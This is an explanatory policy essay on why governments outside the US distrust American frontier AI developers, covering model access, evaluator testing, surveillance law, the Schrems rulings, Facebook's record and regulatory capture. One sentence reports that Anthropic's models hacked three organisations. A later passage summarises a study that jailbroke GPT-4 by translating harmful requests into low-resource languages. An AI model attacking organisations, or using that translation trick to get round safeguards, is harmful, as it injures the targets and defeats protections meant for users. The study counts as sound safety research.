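# Why governments and researchers outside the United States distrust American frontier AI developers, and what this means for international AI governance

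## What other countries have to take on trust

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, build most of them, but people and institutions around the world use them or are affected by their use. Many foreign governments and researchers distrust both these companies and the US government. They fear that a developer may fail to control what it builds, hide what it knows, drop a safety promise once keeping it puts the company at a disadvantage, or cut off customers abroad because the US government orders it to. These doubts increase support for both international AI rules and inspections and national programmes to build AI at home, two policies that are hard to reconcile.

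How much a government has to take on trust depends on whether it could do without American models and how much of them it can examine.

### Where frontier models come from

American organisations released 50 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 30 and South Korean ones 5, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. Companies made more than nine in ten of the models, with 19 from OpenAI and 12 from Google. These figures are only a rough guide to frontier development, because researchers pick the notable models by hand for technical advance, historical importance or frequent citation, and a notable model need not be a frontier model.

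Computing power, which limits how large a model a developer can train and how many users it can serve, is more unevenly distributed. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection on the inputs to AI, used customs records to estimate that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States. About 10% had gone to China, including the chips that China makes itself. Counting chips by owner, wherever they are located, Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

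The American lead in the models themselves is smaller. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model was only 2.7% ahead of its Chinese competition, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*. Heather West of the consultancy Eurasia Group told GZERO Media in *What is the “AI race” anyway?* that Chinese models were four to eight months behind the American frontier. American companies also don't control the whole supply chain, because a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

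How much other countries must take on trust depends a good deal on the size of the American lead. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026) call the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". While the premium is small, a government that distrusts an American developer can use an alternative without giving up much capability. If progress is fast and the premium is large, they argue, the United States has both the incentive and the capacity to keep the best systems from others.

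Geopolitical asymmetry is the gap between the few states that hold power over frontier AI and the many that are exposed to its effects. Vashistha (2026) complains about this gap in the TIME essay *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, arguing that the rest of the world has little say in how the technology is built, tested and governed. Middle powers are states other than the US and China with enough weight to shape AI rules when they act together. They are better placed than most, but Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that none of them can match American or Chinese capabilities alone.

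### What an outsider can see

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour. If a developer publishes them, anyone can download, study and alter the model and run it on their own machines. Otherwise, customers send requests to a remote service and receive answers, and the developer can end that service. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI classified for 2025, developers offered 45 through this kind of service, the most common form of release, and withheld the training code for 80. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data volume or training time of several of their largest models.

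For a closed model, the main public evidence is the developer's own safety report, which describes the tests the company ran before release and what it found. Companies vary widely in how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they make public. The average was 40 out of 100, and xAI got 14. The average a year earlier was 58, but the two are not strictly comparable because the index changed its criteria and its list of companies. Most companies report evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but they seldom give enough detail on method for anyone else to repeat the work. None adequately discloses how far its training data overlap with the test questions. A model trained on those questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

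American companies scored slightly higher than the others in this index, so their secrecy is a poor reason to prefer a non-American developer. Companies that release their models' weights can be secretive too. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential, averaged 30.

Access for outside testers is the remaining source of evidence. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. Testers with black-box access can question the model and read its output, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets testers see all the internals and retrain the model to see how it behaves without its safeguards. The level of access matters because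 when a model fails a dangerous task in a black-box test, it may lack the ability, or the tester may not have found how to elicit it.

Outside testers also usually get only days with a model. Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers have reasons to limit access. Deeper access could leak trade secrets or help someone steal the model's weights, and it takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues think safeguards already common in other industries could address most of these concerns.

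*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on third-party assessment, finds that in practice developers decide what access outside evaluators get. It gives the pre-release tests by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as examples of unusually deep access. Developers granted access unevenly in 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional skill at finding security flaws in software, to selected organisations. AISI tested it. Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's agency confirmed talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The following month, OpenAI offered the EU its latest model, GPT-5.5, while Anthropic had still not opened Mythos to European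 bodies, according to Raconteur's *Anthropic denies EU access to Mythos, so OpenAi rides to the rescue*.

*Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency received Mythos 5 in September but not the newer Mythos 5.1. Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to AISI either, leaving the institute out of its pre-release testing for the first time. A few days earlier, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. By 25 September, there were reports that AISI would not get either company's next models (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

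A government can also have access to a model without having authority over it. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, observes that Britain has the testing expertise but lacks the EU's enforcement power. AISI was able to publish its results on Mythos within six days of the announcement, but it could not have forbidden a release. Limited funding constrains both Britain and the EU. Britain gave its institute £100 million for its first two years and the EU set aside €1 billion to enforce its AI Act, while industry estimates quoted by Chatham House, the London think tank, put capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $527 billion in 2026 alone. Regulators mostly lack the computers and staff to evaluate a frontier model themselves, so they depend on what developers report or agree to show them.

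### Four doubts, and how they come apart

When a foreign government says it does not trust an American developer, it may mean any of four things, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

A foreign government may doubt the company's competence, because even an honest company can overestimate how well it can test and contain its models. In July 2026 Anthropic said that its models had hacked three organisations. The admission is evidence against Anthropic's competence, but it is also some evidence of its candour, because the company would have looked safer if it had kept quiet.

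Candour is whether the company tells outsiders what it knows. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* notes that insight into these models' strengths and weaknesses sits mainly inside the companies that make them. Outsiders therefore cannot easily spot an omission, which makes the problem structural as much as moral. The usual remedy is independent evaluation, in which the developer neither employs nor directs the testers. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees and to let them publish without editorial control. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, welcomed the step in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, but pointed out that AI companies have often paid such evaluators and hired away their staff. He warned that without independent funding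 and guaranteed access, US allies will not regard the system as independent, however good the intentions behind it.

Another doubt is whether a company will keep its voluntary commitments, which are safety promises that no law enforces. A company may make such a promise sincerely and still break it when a competitor pulls ahead. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, raises this objection to the accord that President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives the reports or can impose a penalty.

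The last doubt is whether a company is independent enough to act against Washington's wishes. Home-state control is the US government's legal and political power over what American developers do, including for users abroad. Because of it, a company that passes every other test can still fail this one through no fault of its own. In 2026 Anthropic announced that it would extend access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, according to Winter-Levy and colleagues, the US government directed it to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. Washington later lifted the restriction. Nothing in the episode suggests that Anthropic had misled its partners or changed its mind about serving them.

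The case of Mythos 5.1 is less clear. Anthropic declined to submit the model to AISI, although similar American organisations received it, and gave no public reason, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies. There is no public evidence that Washington ordered Anthropic to withhold the model. But British officials would be unable to tell whether a company had made its own commercial decision or quietly deferred to the White House. This is one way a government's power over its own companies damages trust even when the government doesn't use it.

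### The company or the government

Distrust of the companies and distrust of the US government call for different remedies. Better testing, fuller disclosure and outside audits can address doubts about a developer's competence or candour, but they don't help a hospital or ministry that fears a foreign government will order its service cut off. That fear pushes customers towards models that Washington cannot switch off. In her conversation with GZERO Media, West mentioned customers who worry that the US government will suddenly bring back export controls, and who see this as a reason to run Chinese open-weight models on their own machines. Doing so addresses the risk of a cut-off, but the customer still knows no more about how the developer trained the model or what its tests missed.

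Reducing one kind of distrust can also increase the other. A binding American law would make the companies' safety promises more credible, since someone could enforce them, but it would also give Washington more control over products used around the world. Foreign governments would then want to know how Washington uses that control, and they can see little of this now. The White House runs a voluntary process for testing advanced models for cyber risks but has refused to disclose much about it, so both allies and the US Congress struggle to judge how rigorous or fair it is. Nguyen makes this criticism from inside the American security establishment, which gives it some weight.

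### Distrust and self-interest

Some of what looks like distrust is rivalry. Beijing accuses the United States of pursuing an AI monopoly. The US State Department says a country cannot be a trusted partner in Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, while taking a substantive part in initiatives that promote a competing vision. Both sides are recruiting other countries, and China has founded a World AI Cooperation Organisation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*, attributes the difference in tone between the two to China's need to win over third countries to build a coalition, which the United States already has.

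Commercial interests also give reason for suspicion. OpenAI, which faces cheaper Chinese competitors, reportedly supports a push in Congress to restrict China's access to advanced chips. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute calls many of the industry's safety concerns "very genuinely held" but still sees a conflict of interest. A European or Chinese supplier that warns customers against American models while selling its own deserves the same suspicion.

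Critics with a stake in the outcome can still be right. Two tests of a complaint are more useful than motive: whether it refers to something others can verify, and whether those making it would accept the same demand at home. China and the United States both do badly on the second. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty.

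Critics often accuse the American developers of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. This charge needs evidence about whom the outcome serves. Showing that a company lobbied or helped to draft a rule is not enough, because the rule might be a good one. The charge also applies outside the United States, since France and Germany lobbied successfully to weaken the EU AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models, citing competitiveness.

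### Allies, rivals and poorer states

The governments that voice distrust want different things. Allies such as Britain have had privileged access and fear losing it, while EU institutions have legal powers over the companies but too little information to use them well. China objects to being cut off from advanced chips. Many poorer states have no frontier developers and depend on technology from the United States or China. Chatham House finds that these states tend to put access to infrastructure, data and computing power ahead of writing their own rules. Losing a supplier because of regulation may be worse for them than relying on one they cannot check.

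Kazakhstan, for example, sent its AI minister to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica and to Shanghai three weeks later, where it became a founding member of the Chinese-led organisation. "We don't want this binary choice," said Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat. Such wariness need not reflect public hostility to AI. An essay in IPS Journal reports that people in countries such as India and Nigeria are more enthusiastic about AI than Americans are.

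Many of these governments and researchers propose international oversight as the answer, with standards, testing or inspection of frontier AI under an agreement or body of several states. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for middle powers to share testing facilities, set up common incident reporting, and open their combined markets only to companies that accept testing before release and independent audits. Such arrangements could reduce the doubts about competence, candour and promises, but they would not stop Washington from cutting off a foreign customer unless the United States agreed to limit that power.

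## 2013 to 2022: surveillance, social media and the record of American technology companies

Before ChatGPT existed, foreign officials had formed much of their view of American technology companies from disclosures about surveillance and from the conduct of social media platforms. Google and Meta (then called Facebook) were central to both. OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, played little part, so it is not obvious how far this record should count against them.

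### Snowden and PRISM

In June 2013 the Guardian and the Washington Post began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency. One described PRISM, a programme that collected emails, chats, photographs and files from nine American internet companies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Apple. According to Gellman and Poitras (2013), in *Google, Facebook, Apple, Yahoo deny giving NSA direct access to servers*, the NSA and the FBI were "tapping directly into the central servers" of these companies.

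PRISM ran under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008. A 2014 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, describes the process. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify to a special court which categories of foreign intelligence they want. The court reviews the certification and the procedures for choosing targets, who must be non-Americans believed to be abroad. It does not approve individual targets, and the government need not show probable cause that a target works for a foreign power. The government then sends a company a selector, such as an email address, and the company must hand over the messages to and from it.

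The companies' denials were therefore narrowly accurate, but a foreign customer who relied on them would have got the wrong idea. Phillip, Martinez and Stern (2013) reported in *Internet Companies Deny Offering Government Access to Customer Data* that the companies told ABC News they did not routinely give the government direct access. Obeying a legal order for a particular account is not direct access, and Techdirt's *Don't Fall For Misleading Story Being Spread By NSA* (2014) points out that the companies had not denied obeying such orders. Secrecy rules limited what they could say about them.

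The Post revised its story without marking the changes. The original opening, copied in Bennett's *More NSA and FBI Collection* (2013), described data that let analysts "track a person's movements and contacts over time". A day later, the wording was "track foreign targets". The Post also deleted a statement that the companies "participate knowingly", according to The Week's *Is the NSA PRISM leak much less than it seems?*. The deleted statement was closer to the truth than the claim about the servers, which is still in the 7 June version on the Pulitzer Prize website.

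Cameron Kerry, the acting US secretary of commerce at the time, expected a catastrophe for American companies abroad. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, Kerry (2026) recalls that President Obama made matters worse the next day by reassuring Americans that PRISM "does not apply to U.S. citizens". James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had likewise said that the collection targeted only non-Americans outside the United States. These statements were meant to calm people, but they confirmed to readers in Berlin or Brasília that the law allowed the NSA to target them.

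Customers began looking for European providers and data centres, and Chancellor Angela Merkel called for a "European internet". Kerry says he annoyed some people in the White House by raising the commercial damage in discussions otherwise entirely about national security. The administration later declassified a large amount of material, and a 2014 presidential directive gave foreigners some additional safeguards. Companies published figures showing they had received a modest number of intelligence requests.

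PCLOB found no evidence of bad faith or misconduct and judged the programme valuable against terrorism. It put off the question of what privacy rights foreigners should have. In Access Now's *PCLOB report fails to consider the rights of non-U.S. persons*, Jochai Ben-Avie, the digital rights group's policy director, called the board's failure to address abuses "as disappointing as it is offensive".

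In October 2013 the Washington Post reported that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were copying data as it moved between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad. Google said it had not known about this, and it sped up its work to encrypt those links. If the report was right, a company could be honest with its customers and still be unable to protect their data from the US government.

### The European court and American surveillance law

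Under EU law, companies can send personal data freely to a country outside the bloc if the European Commission has found that the country protects it adequately. From 2000, an arrangement called Safe Harbor allowed transfers to American companies that promised to follow certain privacy principles. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish regulator in 2013 that Snowden's documents showed Facebook could not keep such a promise. In October 2015, the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in the judgment known as Schrems I. Since then, American protection has had to be "essentially equivalent" to Europe's.

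The judgment was open to challenge on how PRISM worked. The court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, had written that PRISM gave the NSA "unrestricted access to mass data". Peter Swire, who had served on Obama's surveillance review panel, replied in a paper for the Future of Privacy Forum (2015) that the programmes were reasonable and lawful. Swire's account of PRISM was more accurate, since the NSA had to pick individual targets. But the court also objected that Europeans had no legal remedy in the United States, and that objection applied however the NSA picked its targets.

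The replacement, Privacy Shield, added an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle complaints from Europeans. The court struck it down in July 2020, in Schrems II. It found that US law did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary and that the ombudsperson could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) gives the same two grounds, privacy and redress, for both rulings. Companies could still use standard contracts to transfer data, but only after checking that the data would be safe in practice. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for transfers under such contracts.

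A third arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, has been in place since July 2023. It relies on an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2022. The order limits electronic spying to twelve permitted objectives, requires it to be necessary and proportionate, and led to a Data Protection Review Court inside the US Department of Justice. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the framework and lost in the EU's General Court in September 2025. He then appealed to the Court of Justice. Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists his four grounds:

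- The rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges do not make them independent.
- An executive order created the review court, so it is not a tribunal "established by law".
- US agencies can collect data in bulk without prior approval from an independent authority.
- The president can secretly update the list of objectives for bulk collection.

The appeal was still pending on 19 November 2026, when *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reported that more than 3,700 organisations were using the framework. *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* (Nash, 2025) calls the framework politically fragile. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed all three Democrats from the five-member PCLOB (Satish, 2026, *Third Time's the Charm?*). This left the board without a quorum and disrupted its annual review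 of the framework's complaint system. The US Supreme Court then upheld Trump's decision to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces companies' commitments under the framework, without cause. European data protection authorities asked the Commission in July 2026 to look at the framework again, and Schrems is preparing another case.

Officials on both sides told Duball's audience that the dismissal had changed nothing in practice. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission argued that the ruling mostly concerns commercial enforcement rather than government access to data. The distinction is fair but doesn't answer Latombe's point that the president can also remove the review court's judges. *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* (Scott, 2026) reports that the court had received two complaints by May 2026. The number may be low because few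 Europeans are worried, or because people rarely learn that an intelligence agency has read their messages.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, with little practical effect so far. A court approval from March allows collection to continue until March 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified that collection of foreign communications had not declined substantially. Congress is divided over whether to attach renewal to the annual defence bill and whether officials should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026), but settling either dispute would change little for foreigners.

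The US government can fairly say that its agencies follow the rules, but those rules allow them to spy on foreign governments. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which the staff issued without a board vote, puts the NSA's compliance with targeting rules at 99.82% or better from 2021 to 2024. However, "foreign governments and related entities" are one of the four categories on which agencies may collect, so a high compliance rate does not reassure a foreign ministry that is a lawful target. The Section 702 programme is also unlikely to end soon, as 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 drew on it.

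European governments also have a poor record on surveillance. GCHQ was a partner in several of the programmes that Snowden exposed, and in 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's system of bulk interception had violated privacy rights. So some of the complaint against the United States is about who does the spying. But the American think tank Third Way considers the complaint serious enough to raise with Congress. *Guide to Section 702 Reform*, which it published, asks lawmakers to address "the international distrust of U.S. tech companies that comply with Section 702".

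### The CLOUD Act

Another American law, the CLOUD Act of March 2018, requires providers under US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" for criminal investigations, wherever they store it. The act settled a dispute that began in 2013, when US prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for emails on a server in Dublin. Microsoft refused and won on appeal, and Congress passed the act before the Supreme Court could decide the case.

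Under the CLOUD Act, US investigators need legal process to obtain data from American companies. For the content of messages, this generally means a warrant from a judge who finds probable cause of a crime. Europeans often exaggerate the act's reach, describing it as giving Washington free access to anything on an American server. The act also lets the US sign agreements under which each side's police can request data directly from the other's companies, and the US has signed them with Britain and Australia.

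Under the act, moving a ministry's files to Frankfurt does not put them beyond the reach of US authorities if an American company controls the servers. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft's legal director in France, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent. He said under oath that he could not, and added that no such transfer had ever happened. For procurement officials who want certainty, the lack of a guarantee matters more, and it has become a standard argument for replacing American suppliers.

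### Facebook in Myanmar, Cambridge Analytica and Free Basics

The platform scandals raise doubts about the companies themselves. In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing and burning against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. In March 2018 Marzuki Darusman, chair of the UN's fact-finding mission on Myanmar, said social media had played a "determining role".

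The mission's full report that September was more careful. It concluded that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hate in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. It described the company's response as "slow and ineffective" and called for an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence. Facebook could not give the mission figures on hate speech in Myanmar, which made the company's response hard to assess.

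Facebook conceded part of this in November 2018, when it published an assessment it had commissioned and admitted that it had not done enough to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Reuters had found that in early 2015 only two people reviewing problem posts for the company could speak Burmese. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) went further, arguing that Facebook's ranking algorithms had actively amplified the hatred. The neglect is well established, but nobody knows how much of the violence would have happened without Facebook, and it may be impossible to find out.

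The claims about Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, held up less well. In March 2018 the Observer and the New York Times reported that it had obtained Facebook data through a personality quiz app. A few hundred thousand people had installed the app, which also collected their friends' data, and Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Facebook had known about the collection since 2015 and had accepted assurances that the data had been deleted. In 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle American charges that it had violated a 2012 order by misleading users about their control over their data.

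Britain's Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, reported in 2020 that Cambridge Analytica had not been involved in the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries and that its methods mostly used commonly available technology. Many people had believed that the firm's psychological profiles swung both the referendum and the 2016 US election. Foreign legislators still learned from the affair that they had little power to make an American executive answer their questions. When representatives of nine parliaments met in London in November 2018 to question Mark Zuckerberg, he declined to come, and they left an empty chair for him.

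India's dispute with Facebook was about market power. Facebook's Free Basics service let people with cheap phones use a selection of websites, including Facebook, without paying for data. Facebook argued that some internet access was better than none. Critics replied that one company would decide which parts of the internet millions of new users saw. When India's telecoms regulator held a consultation, Facebook urged its users to send a prepared message of support, and the regulator complained that these messages did not answer its questions.

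On 8 February 2016 the regulator banned operators from charging different prices for data depending on the content, which ended Free Basics in India. The rule applied to the whole market, and the regulator had not found that Facebook had broken the law or harmed anyone. Marc Andreessen, a member of Facebook's board, then tweeted that anti-colonialism had been an economic catastrophe for India. He apologised and Zuckerberg disowned the remark, but critics who already called the scheme colonial could now quote a Facebook board member in support.

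### Digital colonialism

Researchers from or focused on the global South turned such episodes into a general critique. Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, argues in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) that technology companies now exercise a kind of control that colonial powers once imposed by force. The companies do this by supplying infrastructure and by presenting social problems as technical ones that their products can solve. These products carry assumptions from the societies that built them and can crowd out local products. Birhane also criticises African start-ups that talk about people's data as a resource to mine, so her argument is about a way of doing business as well as the United States.

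In *Decolonial AI*, also from 2020, Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac organise the critique around three harms. The first is algorithmic oppression, where automated systems entrench the subordination of one group to another. The second is exploitation, where companies use poorer populations as cheap labour or test subjects. One of their examples is Cambridge Analytica, which tried out its tools on elections in Nigeria and Kenya. The third is dispossession, where a few countries write the rules and the rest have little influence over them. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, so this criticism partly came from inside the industry.

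An obvious weakness of the comparison with colonialism is that nobody conquered Facebook's users, many of whom valued the service, and India's regulator could end Free Basics with one regulation. But refusing is much harder for a small state with a less valuable market, or for a population that already depends on one platform. Much of the critique also applies to Chinese companies that sell surveillance systems or phones in Africa. The critique is persuasive as an account of unequal bargaining power, but it doesn't show that American companies are unusually bad.

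In AI, the clearest case for the exploitation charge is data labelling in Kenya. Billy Perrigo reported in TIME in January 2023 that OpenAI had hired Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company, to label descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter that helps keep such material out of ChatGPT. Sama's workers in Nairobi took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, and the minimum wage for a receptionist there was $1.52. OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama said that this fee covered all its costs and that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax.

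Several workers told TIME that the work had scarred them mentally. They said they read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the figure at 70. They also found the counselling inadequate, which Sama disputed. OpenAI confirmed that Sama's Kenyan employees had worked on the filter. Their pay was low by American standards and close to the legal minimum for some local office work. Whether it was fair depends on whether it is compared with American or local pay, and on how much people should be paid to read about child abuse.

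### What carries over to today's developers

Almost all of the surveillance law that covers older technology companies also covers AI developers. Section 702 applies to companies that offer the public data storage or processing. Congress widened the definition of a provider in 2024, although the government told PCLOB that it uses the new wording narrowly. A company that stores people's conversations with a chatbot very probably falls under Section 702, whatever its mission, and the CLOUD Act applies to it in the same way. The stakes may be higher than they were with email because, as Kerry observes, people are opening growing parts of their lives to AI agents. But these laws only compel a company to hand over data, so they are a reason to worry about confidentiality, not evidence that Washington will cut off a service, which would require other powers.

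AI developers may face harsher liability law than Facebook did. Section 230, a US statute, protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. But a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own product, and Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote the statute, has said it should not cover such output.

The commercial incentives of social media companies apply less directly to AI developers. Facebook sold advertising, so it gained from whatever kept people on the site, and this incentive is central to Amnesty's explanation of Facebook's role in Myanmar. Google and Meta still earn most of their revenue from advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly sold subscriptions and access to their models, though OpenAI said in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT.

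All of these companies are tempted to enter markets before they can serve them safely. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several of these languages, they got GPT-4 to comply with 79% of the requests, compared with under 1% in English. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current models. But it shows that OpenAI, which has a safety mission, released a product whose safeguards worked far better in English, as Facebook had done in Myanmar.

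Foreign officials have reason to discount a mission statement, since Google once told its staff not to be evil and Facebook's mission was to make the world more open and connected. OpenAI and Anthropic can also point to their structure. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose against profit. Officials have less reason to treat Cambridge Analytica as evidence about Anthropic, which did not yet exist, but the Kenyan contracts do count directly against OpenAI.

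The old cases are most useful for showing governments what to ask for. After the killings in Myanmar, the UN mission needed country-level data from Facebook and could not get it. A regulator can ask an AI developer in advance which local languages it has tested its safeguards in, how many of its reviewers speak them, and what it will disclose if something goes wrong.

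## From 2023: developers ask for regulation and lobby over its content

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for a government agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke those licences. Eight months earlier, his company had argued to EU officials that its models should be exempt from the strictest part of the EU's planned AI Act. American developers have since asked for regulation many times and lobbied over its content. Foreign governments have reason to care about the outcome, because American law affects how safe a model is for users everywhere and foreigners have no vote on it.

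### How an industry captures its regulator

The economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account of regulatory capture describes established companies seeking strict rules, such as licences, to keep competitors out. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more broadly, as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, weak rules can result from capture as easily as excessive ones.

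In January and February 2024 Kevin Wei, the lead author, held 17 anonymous interviews with experts on AI policy. Most worked in American government, universities or think tanks. Four of the interviews were with people from EU or British civil society, and none of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Wei showed them a list of ways in which companies influence policy and asked which mattered most. Four came up most often:

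- Agenda-setting (15 of 17 interviews): companies influence which problems and remedies officials consider. They may warn that regulation would hand the AI race to China, or publish their own safety policies, which lawmakers then use as a starting point.
- Advocacy (13): companies lobby officials through private meetings, dinners and trade associations.
- Academic capture (10): companies influence what researchers study by supplying money, jobs and computing power.
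- Information management (9): companies hold back facts about their models, or release mainly the flattering ones. One interviewee's example was how little OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4.

These numbers measure how many experts thought a method important, not how well it works. The sample was small and not random, and the study covered only American policy. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured that policy. They also named 14 goals for AI regulation, so they would often disagree about whether a given law harms the public interest.

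Figures on access to officials are more reliable. Wei and colleagues cite counts showing that industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, and that 77% of the AI meetings registered by senior European Commission members that year were with industry.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is by Abeba Birhane, the critic of algorithmic colonisation, and six co-authors, most of them at European universities. They read 100 news articles and marked 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms. The articles covered the EU AI Act negotiations and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. The most common mechanisms included attempts to steer public debate and evasions or contested readings of existing law. The usual justifications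 were that regulation stifles innovation, creates red tape or harms the national interest.

Birhane and colleagues want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Their count of 249 instances supports this less than it appears to. It records tactics that journalists reported, and the paper doesn't try to measure how much capture occurs. Under Wei's definition, many of these instances would be attempts at capture whose effect on the law nobody has established.

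### Academic capture

A government that distrusts a developer's safety claims will often ask a university for a second opinion, so company influence over academics could undermine one of the main checks on the companies. Most universities lack the computers to study very large models, so their researchers depend on the companies for access. Companies also fund laboratories and doctoral students, and some pay academics who keep their university posts and publish under the university's name.

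All of this can happen without anyone falsifying a result. A former congressional staffer told Wei that companies can simply support people who already agree with them. Another interviewee described standing with a group of researchers at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, who were all very critical of corporate influence. When asked, a large share of them said they had at some point had ties to Google's DeepMind.

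Birhane and colleagues published their paper at FAccT, which they list among the conferences that large technology companies sponsor, so sponsorship doesn't keep hostile research out. Some research never happens because nobody outside the companies has the models or computers for it, and its absence is much harder to detect.

### What OpenAI asked of the EU

The seven-page paper OpenAI sent to Brussels in September 2022 became public only when Perrigo (2023) obtained it through freedom of information requests for *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. It dealt mainly with the AI Act's "high risk" category, which imposes strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight. The table compares OpenAI's main requests with the law the EU adopted in 2024.

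| OpenAI's request in 2022 | The final AI Act |
|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose models as high risk by default | High-risk status depends on what a system is for, but general-purpose models have separate duties |
| Drop an amendment that would make a system high risk if people could mistake its output for human work | The Act has no such rule and requires labelling instead |
| Exempt minor uses in education and employment, such as drafting job descriptions | The Act exempts systems that do not materially influence decisions |

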